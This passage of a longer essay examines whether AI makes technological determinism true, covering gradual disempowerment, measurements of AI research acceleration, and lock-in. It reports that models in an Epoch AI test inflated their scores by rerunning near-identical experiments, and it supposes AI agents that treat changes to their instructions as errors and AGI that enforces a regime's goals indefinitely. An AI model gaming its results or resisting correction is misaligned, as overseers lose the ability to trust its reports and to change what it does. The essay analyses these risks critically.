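| Engineers | A company loses many of its engineers and its releases stay on schedule | Fewer protests, because engineers may simply agree with the company |
| Consumers | Companies earn a growing share of revenue from products that no household buys or uses, even indirectly | Rising household spending, which can accompany a shrinking share of demand |
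| Workers | Strikes no longer interrupt production | Rising wages, which may come shortly before a collapse |
| Voters | Laws on AI follow public opinion less closely than they used to | High turnout at elections |
| Officials | Officials approve AI recommendations in which auditors have planted errors | A human signature on every decision |
| Experts | Specialists working without AI find fewer of the flaws that testers have planted | More published research, which AI may have written |

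In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed a more drastic test, in which people disconnect a system for a time to find out how much they have come to depend on it. The insurance company could run its claims department without AI agents for one week a year. If the department could not get through the week, the company's directors would learn that they could no longer choose to stop using the agents.

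### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it would be enough to use one institution to repair another, for example by using the state to protect workers from the market. First, institutions can spread harm to each other as easily as they correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. Second, the incentives to replace people are much the same everywhere, so the institution meant to do the repairing may also be losing its human influence. Third, a repair can move the problem somewhere else.

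Suppose the 170 clerks who lost their jobs at the insurance company vote for a government that taxes AI profits and pays them a generous income. They now depend on the government instead of an employer, and the government has gained power over them and no longer needs their taxes. It depends on the AI companies' profits instead. When a senator proposes to slow AI down, the finance ministry warns that benefits would have to fall, so the former clerks have a reason to oppose the senator. Society's influence on AI could weaken in this way even though everyone acted sensibly and the clerks' vote did influence policy at first.

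Culture affects how society directs technology because it shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas used to depend on human communities to survive, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI can produce and spread ideas without that limit. It can also supply affection and patience that people find hard to get from each other. Someone who considers a chatbot a close friend may resist rules that would change or remove it.

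In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline remain technologically deterministic because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows a trend, above all organised resistance. He cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots that began in 1830, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He expects more such resistance to AI, partly because many of the workers it displaces are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also doubts that a single process would unfold worldwide, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. His term "social singularity" means the point at which people's reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI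 before the breakthrough arrives.

The historical cases support Jedlička more than he claims. He says that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, judged the Swing Riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. The charge of determinism against Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair, since they say that people can still intervene and they discuss revolt. They argue that revolt would become harder once governments could use AI to predict unrest and could suppress it without human soldiers. The labourers of 1830 lived among the machines they broke, and farmers needed their labour at harvest. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people's channels of influence over technology still work, and Jedlička's examples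 come from such a time. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

People might also become better at steering technology. Much of the case for determinism rests on how badly large groups have coordinated in the past, but they could improve. Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that bargain on behalf of individuals, and better forecasting. One of their examples is the conditional prediction market, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a given policy, so voters can compare likely results before choosing. AI might make all of these cheap to run. But companies and governments that want to avoid restraint will have the same tools, and a citizen who relies on an AI delegate has to trust a system she probably cannot check. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete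 and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### When AI does AI research

Engineers and experts would lose the most influence over technology if AI took over the development of AI. Clarence Ayres thought that technology drives its own growth because every new tool can be combined with the old ones, but in his day people still had to combine them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no previous technology could speed up its own development autonomously.

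METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued through the two years that a legislature might spend on a law, they would grow by a factor of

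2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102

The best public models can now complete tasks with checkable answers that would take a person up to 27 hours. If legislators began drafting rules for those models, the models available by the time they finished could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of work for one person. The European Union has already faced a mild version of this problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the act entered into force in 2024. Legislators could partly avoid the problem by writing duties that apply at any level of ability, or by letting an agency update the thresholds.

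The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time were 10 per cent longer or shorter, the hundredfold growth would instead be about 67-fold or 170-fold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The next hundredfold increase may therefore be harder than an earlier one.

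A larger doubt is whether AI's gains extend to tasks that require judgement. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, but judgement is harder to score and so harder to train. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside the companies. One extrapolation estimated that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes for real work. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic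 may be ahead of both companies, but these explanations would have to account for a very large gap.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

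Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Competition is a plausible reason for secrecy, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But experts outside the two organisations cannot check those conclusions, so Anthropic's decision, rather than the difficulty of understanding the technology, already limits this channel of influence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

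*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether two models could do research alone, rather than just speed it up. Each model had to invent a method for improving a trained model, with 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

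Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still could not match it. Owen and Bye infer that AI still has trouble both having ideas and carrying them out.

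These findings are compatible with METR's. A researcher whose assistants write and run experiments in an hour instead of a week can progress much faster, even if the assistants never have a good idea of their own. For now, the few people who choose the ideas and check the results may have more influence than before, because each of their decisions directs more work. They would lose that influence once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher and expects it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. Epoch AI's test is a reason to expect it later, although the test covers one method and models improve quickly.

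Even full automation might not produce a runaway acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the process into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second step could fail if experiments need scarce computer chips. If the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the first five generations take 40 months and the next five only 13. But if experiments need at least six months per generation, the next five take 30 months. Davidson thinks that METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about such limits, since progress has already doubled without meeting one, but that limits could still appear later. Thirty months is enough time for a legislature to take useful action, and it can also create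 a limit itself by restricting the supply of chips.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent in deciding its own future. They consider even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal".

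Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a better model changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to replace a central steam engine and its belts with separate motors and then redesign the building. Hospitals and courts also move slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, since a very capable system can do only what people give it access to do. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

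*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on office work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average. In a later round of tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. An insurer that relied on such models would want experienced people to check their work.

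The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A laboratory that builds a better research agent can use it the same afternoon, without retraining nurses or rebuilding a factory, and METR's estimate of doubled progress comes from such a laboratory. Slow adoption elsewhere would give people more time to respond, but it does not contradict Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual by definition. Whether supervision preserves people's influence depends on what the supervisors can do. A clerk has some control over an agent if they can stop it and investigate a refused claim, but almost none if they must approve 400 decisions an hour.

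### Whether rule by AI would be technological determinism

*The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warns that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines. Earlier writers described people losing control without machines deciding anything. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French social theorist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods rationally developed for efficiency, from assembly lines to advertising. He argued that once people know which method is most efficient, nobody really chooses it. The person who appears to choose only registers the result, and Ellul remarked that a machine could do the same.

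Winner described a related process, reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company that has built too many power stations may advertise electric heating to increase demand, even though nobody had planned to make people want more electricity. In both writers' accounts, technology has requirements but no purposes.

AI agents may be different because they might pursue goals. In a modest sense, an agent pursues a goal if it looks for another way to reach the same result when the first way fails. The models in Epoch AI's test did something like this when they could not find a better method and instead repeated runs to get a better score. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and inflating a score is very different from governing. If agents with stable goals of their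 own came to direct research, investment and lawmaking, and people could not overrule them, people would have lost control of technology. But this alone would not make hard determinism true.

One way to tell which had happened is to ask whether agents with different goals would build different worlds. If agents that valued wilderness would build a different world from agents that valued computing power, then choices would still determine the course of technology, but AI would be making them. This transfer of agency resembles conquest. After 1521 the Spanish decided much of what people in Mexico built, and the Aztecs lost control of their own technology, but that did not mean Mexican technology had begun to develop by a logic of its own. A constructivist could study the agents as one more social group with interests, and might find that they disagreed with one another.

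Competition could also force AI agents to build much the same things whatever they valued. This would happen if any group of agents that spared the wilderness lost its resources to a group that did not. Dafoe's theory of competition would then apply to AI as it now applies to people, and it would be right to call the outcome determinism. Kulveit and colleagues' central scenario is closer to this than to conquest, since it can happen without any AI seeking power. They stress that every system could follow its instructions faithfully while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. If a few executives could still redirect the agents, neither description would fit, because power would only have moved from many people to a few.

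If the agents' goals would decide the outcome, the people who train them now have enormous influence, and teaching AI good values is the most important task. Good values would make little difference if competition would decide it, and people would have to change what competition rewards. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because companies working in an economy devoted to endless growth would train their AI to pursue growth too.

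Human control of AI agents requires that living people can still change what the agents do. Giving the agents their original goals is a weaker form of influence. Jedlička uses the phrase "foundational imprints" for early choices about data and training that leave lasting traces in later models. A man who leaves his house to a charity on condition that nobody ever paints it has a similar influence over its colour, but he cannot change his mind after his death. Agents that forever carried out the wishes people had in 2026 would likewise not be under human control, even though their goals came from human designers.

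Determinism could also be true of the handover of decisions to AI agents but not of what happens afterwards. Competition might leave companies and governments with no real alternative to handing over their decisions, but the agents might then be free to choose among many options.

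## How a technological course becomes hard or impossible to reverse

Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI agents may later want to take them back. Lock-in means that an earlier choice has become very hard or impossible to reverse. If reversal is only very hard, people keep some control, because they could still change course if enough of them made the effort, but they have no control if it is impossible.

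### Technological momentum

In its first month with AI agents, the insurance company could have gone back to clerks for little more than a cancellation fee. After ten years, it would have to recruit for a job that hardly anyone had learned since the switch, write down rules that only the software had been following, and explain the extra cost to its shareholders.

Thomas Hughes called this growing resistance technological momentum, and thought large technical systems acquire it as they mature. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, quote his description of a mass of machines and organisations with a "perceptible rate of growth or velocity". Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counted investment banks, regulatory agencies and university engineering departments as parts of an electricity system, along with its turbines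 and high-voltage lines. Many people in these organisations have money or careers that depend on the system staying much as it is.

Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities using 10 different frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. Hughes traced this variety to the British attachment to local government, but it also had momentum, because merging the systems required owners to scrap generators that still worked, customers to replace motors, and councils to give up their influence over supply. When Britain built a national grid, it adopted 50 cycles a second, and north-east England, which used 40, had to convert.

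*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) adds the specialised knowledge of engineers and designers to the sources of momentum. Hughes found an example in Elmer Sperry, one of the inventors of the gyrocompass. Sperry rarely met an established manufacturer willing to abandon products it had invested heavily in, so he often had to create a new company as well as a new device.

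Contracts and political promises have a similar effect. *Entrapment in large technology systems* points out that investors will not risk building a large system without such commitments, but that the same commitments can keep an inferior technology in use long after people should have abandoned it. In 1994 Britain opened a plant at Sellafield to recover plutonium and uranium from used nuclear fuel, and closed its prototype of the fast reactors that were supposed to use the plutonium. Foreign customers had paid for much of the plant in advance, and it ran until 2018.

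Momentum can look permanent to people who live with it. *Momentum* gives the example of American cars, which led to remote suburbs and the removal of public transport, so that most Americans now need a car for daily life. But the electric trams that cars replaced had also been a mature system, with tracks, power stations and trained staff. Sovacool and colleagues list both trams and British coal among the large systems that declined. Coal produced about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired power station closed in 2024. A carbon tax, pollution rules and cheaper alternatives were enough to bring this about, although Hughes thought that only something as drastic as a war could normally break the momentum of a large system.

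### Collingridge's dilemma

A society could avoid most of these costs by acting early, but that is when it knows least about what a technology will do. This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* (2025) explains that a technology's effects are hard to predict until its use is widespread, and by then it is much harder to control. One of Collingridge's examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

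Waiting can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Suppose regulators could make a technology safe for $1 billion now or $20 billion in ten years. If they think there is a 3 per cent chance that the change will be needed, waiting has an expected cost of $600 million (3 per cent of $20 billion), so they wait. They should act early only if the chance is above 5 per cent, but at that stage they have little evidence to tell 3 per cent from 10.

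Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct later. The insurance company could keep a few dozen clerks in practice and store its records in a form that any supplier's agents could read. This would cost money every year, even if the company never needed to change course.

The Collingridge dilemma fits AI imperfectly. Many researchers predicted harm from AI long before it was in wide use, so ignorance of its effects is only part of the difficulty. Rivalry between laboratories can also make control hard from the start, whereas Collingridge assumed that early control is relatively easy.

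### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because more mechanics learn to repair it. Like momentum, increasing returns can keep people using a system they already have, but they can also determine which system people adopt in the first place. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed these effects in a 1989 paper on competing technologies.

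Suppose a user values technology B at 10 and technology A at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If a people have already adopted A and b people have adopted B, she chooses A when

6 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b

So once A leads by more than 40 adopters (a − b > 40), even she chooses A, although she would prefer B if both had the same number of users.

Suppose that half of all users share her tastes, half have the opposite tastes, and they arrive in random order. At first they all follow their own preferences, and the lead goes up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Eventually one technology gets 41 adopters ahead, and everybody chooses it from then on. Reaching that lead takes an average of 41², or 1,681, adopters. Each technology has an even chance of winning, but if a government order gives A a lead of 20 at the start, A's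 chance rises to 61/82, or about 74 per cent.

In Arthur's model, nobody could have predicted the winner from users' tastes or the technologies themselves. The model therefore counts against the idea that technology can follow only one path, though it also explains why people may find it so hard to leave the path they are on.

Leaving an established technology may only require people to move together. Suppose technologies A and B are each worth more to a user when more people use them. A has 1,000 users and B has none, but an improvement then adds 10 to B's value for everyone. A user who always preferred B gets a value of 106 from A, and would get only 20 from B if she switched alone. If everyone switched, she would get about 120, and users who preferred A would get about 116 instead of 110. Everyone would gain, but no one has a reason to go first. A government can solve this problem by setting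 a date for everyone to switch. Sweden did this on 3 September 1967, when drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right early in the morning, although 83 per cent of voters had rejected the change in a referendum twelve years before.

Clear cases in which the worse technology won are hard to find. The best-known candidate is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David presented in 1985 as a poor design that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better, and that its inventor had been involved in some of the tests. Increasing returns clearly help keep QWERTY in use, but it may not be much worse than the alternative.

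### Spending on AI data centres

AI companies are building data centres on a scale that could give AI considerable momentum. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That August, Louisiana regulators allowed the electricity company Entergy to build three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply a data centre for Meta. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but such plants can run for 30 or more, so Entergy will have a strong incentive to find another large customer when the contract ends.

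Once a company has paid to build something, a policy that would have prevented the project may no longer stop it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, the owner needs revenue of at least $3 billion a year to justify building it. Once it is built, the owner will keep running it as long as annual revenue exceeds $1 billion. A tax that reduced annual revenue from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion would have prevented construction, but it would not close the finished data centre.

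The same tax would prevent the owner from replacing the chips when they wear out or become obsolete. Companies replace AI chips much sooner than railways replace their tracks, so governments that act too late for one generation of chips can still influence the next. The buildings and power plants last longer, but they have uses other than advanced AI. The physical equipment therefore gives AI less momentum than one might expect from its price. The financing may give AI more momentum, because lenders, pension funds and towns that rely on property taxes will lose money if demand for AI falls, and they can lobby against limits.

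Increasing returns favour some suppliers. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and each new tool makes those chips more attractive to the next programmer. But Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and AI agents that write code should reduce the work of moving software from one chip to another. Customers can also change models fairly easily, since most models accept instructions in ordinary language.

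Increasing returns may entrench AI in general more than they entrench any one AI company. If most insurers use AI agents, hospitals may start sending claims formatted for agents, with thousands of pages of supporting data. Clerks would then be less useful to every insurer, including those that had kept them. Returning to clerks would be very expensive for a single insurer, but a law requiring claims that people can read would make it cheaper for all of them.

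### Software, agents and later generations

Owners can choose something else when equipment wears out, but software doesn't wear out, and people can move it to new machines. In *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, Héder (2021) defines technological lock-in as the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a particular technological course. He argues that digital technology is especially suited to lock-in because copying it costs almost nothing, and that AI is even more so because it can be both software and an autonomous agent. He also suggests that the intense effort to regulate AI may reflect its potential for lock-in.

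Héder's Hungarian dissertation *Az MI etika új hullámai* (2024) explains how software locks people in. Once a program does a job well enough, it spreads quickly, and competitors have little reason to pay for another. Héder estimates that the world's roughly six billion users rely on no more than five to ten programs for any type of task. Rewriting a widely used program may cost more than its current users are willing to pay. In April 2020, for example, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's computers could not handle the number of unemployment claims.

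Héder thinks AI adds another source of lock-in, because large language models learn from text that people wrote before AI-generated text became common, and nobody can collect such text again from scratch. This argument is weaker than the one about copying, because the old text still exists and a later developer with access to it could train a very different model on it. Héder also thinks lock-in to AI is probably less severe than lock-in to climate change, and notes that the rules in some older kinds of AI are easy to replace.

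AI agents could make a technological course harder to reverse by combining the durability of software with a human official's ability to act. An old COBOL program may be expensive to replace but does nothing to prevent its replacement, while a powerful official may fight to keep an old policy but cannot copy himself and will eventually retire. If thousands of identical AI agents ran a tax office and treated any change to their instructions as an error to correct, they would all respond to reformers in the same way, and none would retire. Developers can still retrain or switch off today's models, so this remains a possibility rather than a description of current AI.

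It is doubtful whether such lock-in would be technological determinism. Héder's dissertation says that lock-in requires only that some changes be hard or impossible to undo, not that technology develop autonomously. He describes power between generations as one-way, because earlier people can affect the circumstances of later people but not the reverse. His example is a region that has become too hot for people to survive without air conditioning, where inhabitants can choose which air conditioner to use but not whether to use one.

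For those inhabitants, the situation resembles hard determinism, because nothing they decide will make air conditioning unnecessary. But hard determinism also implies that earlier people had no alternatives. Héder infers that they did, because France and its neighbours made different choices about nuclear power. A course that earlier people could have changed is a result of human choices, even if later people cannot change it.

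"Rule by earlier people" describes deliberate attempts to bind later generations better than it describes unintended effects. A factory owner who burned coal in 1900 was not trying to govern anyone in 2026. The West German constitution of 1949, by contrast, forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity. This rule works only because living judges, officials and voters continue to respect it, and Germans could still adopt a new constitution. Earlier people would have much more power over later ones if AI could enforce their rules without anyone's cooperation.

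### How AI could hold a course fixed

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long such enforcement could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They mainly argue that this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

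One argument that AI could make a technological course hard to reverse begins with its ability to preserve values. Writing preserves only what its authors thought to write down, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem that arose last year. A stored AI that had learned a set of values in detail could answer new questions about them. Its owners could also protect it from damage by keeping several copies and correcting any data that differs from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

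The institution would also have to act on these values and overcome resistance. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant government that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution. The government gives the AGI authority over military and police robots and stores copies of it around the world. As later versions learn and change, officials restart the original to check that the new versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI would enforce.

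Past regimes fell partly because they depended on people, who could desert, rebel or die. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so longer lives alone would do little to preserve a regime. Replacing human soldiers and officials with AI would probably do much more, because the regime would no longer need people's cooperation. Gradual disempowerment would weaken people's influence for the same reason.

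MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need to suppress opposition, because most of the population would probably be AI and he could have it designed to support him. The test for human control would then reveal little, because earlier people would have ensured that nobody wanted a different course.

Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" in a broader sense than most writers on technology. They call a feature of society locked in once the uncertainty about its long-term future has fallen sharply, even if somebody could still change it. A regime that only its dictator could change would meet this definition if he almost certainly never would end it, even though he could do so tomorrow.

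### How long a fixed course could last

Whether a regime is permanent depends on its chance of breaking down each year. If this chance is always h, the probability that the regime survives for t years is (1 − h)^t, and half of all such regimes fail within

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

years.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Half fail within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
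|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001% | About 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

If regimes have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, half will fail within 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union lasted. Even a regime with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent, far lower than any government in history could claim, would almost certainly fail within a million years.

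MacAskill replies that a regime could become safer as it aged. Rulers who were secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime could last indefinitely this way only if its risk of failure fell quickly enough. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of failing in its first 10 years and the same chance in each later period, with each period twice as long as the last. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, 35 per cent of such regimes would survive, and eventually none would. If the chance of failure instead halved with each period, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, about 81 per cent would last indefinitely.

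Rivalry is one reason to doubt that the danger would fall so far. The argument for extreme stability starts from an institution that already dominates the world, and reaching that position may be the hardest part. Until then, a regime that avoids new ideas to protect its values may fall behind rivals that accept them, as Japan did before American warships arrived in 1853. MacAskill replies that rivals could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, but he concedes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles, were temporary. Dividing the world among several regimes also makes it more likely that at least one will break down. If ten independent regimes each had a 0.01 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the probability that all ten would last 1,000 years would be only 37 per cent.

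Surprises are harder to estimate. Natural disasters are a minor threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that one destroys civilisation. The greater danger to a regime is an event that affects every copy of its AI at once, such as an attack on a software flaw that they all share. Storing copies in different countries would not protect against that. MacAskill expects technological surprises to end once people have discovered nearly everything, but nobody knows how far away that is. The rulers also could not learn from experience that they were safe, since a regime with an almost 3 per cent chance of breaking down each year would still have a 5 per cent chance of surviving its first century.

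The argument is weakest on the copying of values. Error correction can keep an AI's stored data exactly as it was, including any goal that the designers specified badly. It also doesn't determine how old values apply to new facts. An AGI that had to protect democracy might have to decide whether a digital person who makes a million copies of herself gets a million votes. Two copies of the AGI that learned about the case in a different order might disagree.

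Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They suggest having many copies judge a case independently, resetting them often and, as a last resort, keeping them away from arguments that might change their goals. An institution could even stop progress in philosophy or technology. That would make its values more stable but leave it less able to deal with rivals and surprises. Extreme stability seems possible for a regime with no serious rivals, but the case for it is much weaker in a divided world.

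Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was among the weakest parts of his case. Finnveden and colleagues, who later published a more detailed argument, concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals its own founders could never change. People might prefer one that resisted every source of change except a few they approved of, such as democratic votes. An AI that reliably enforced the result of every future election would also be a form of lock-in, but it would help later generations keep control of their technology.
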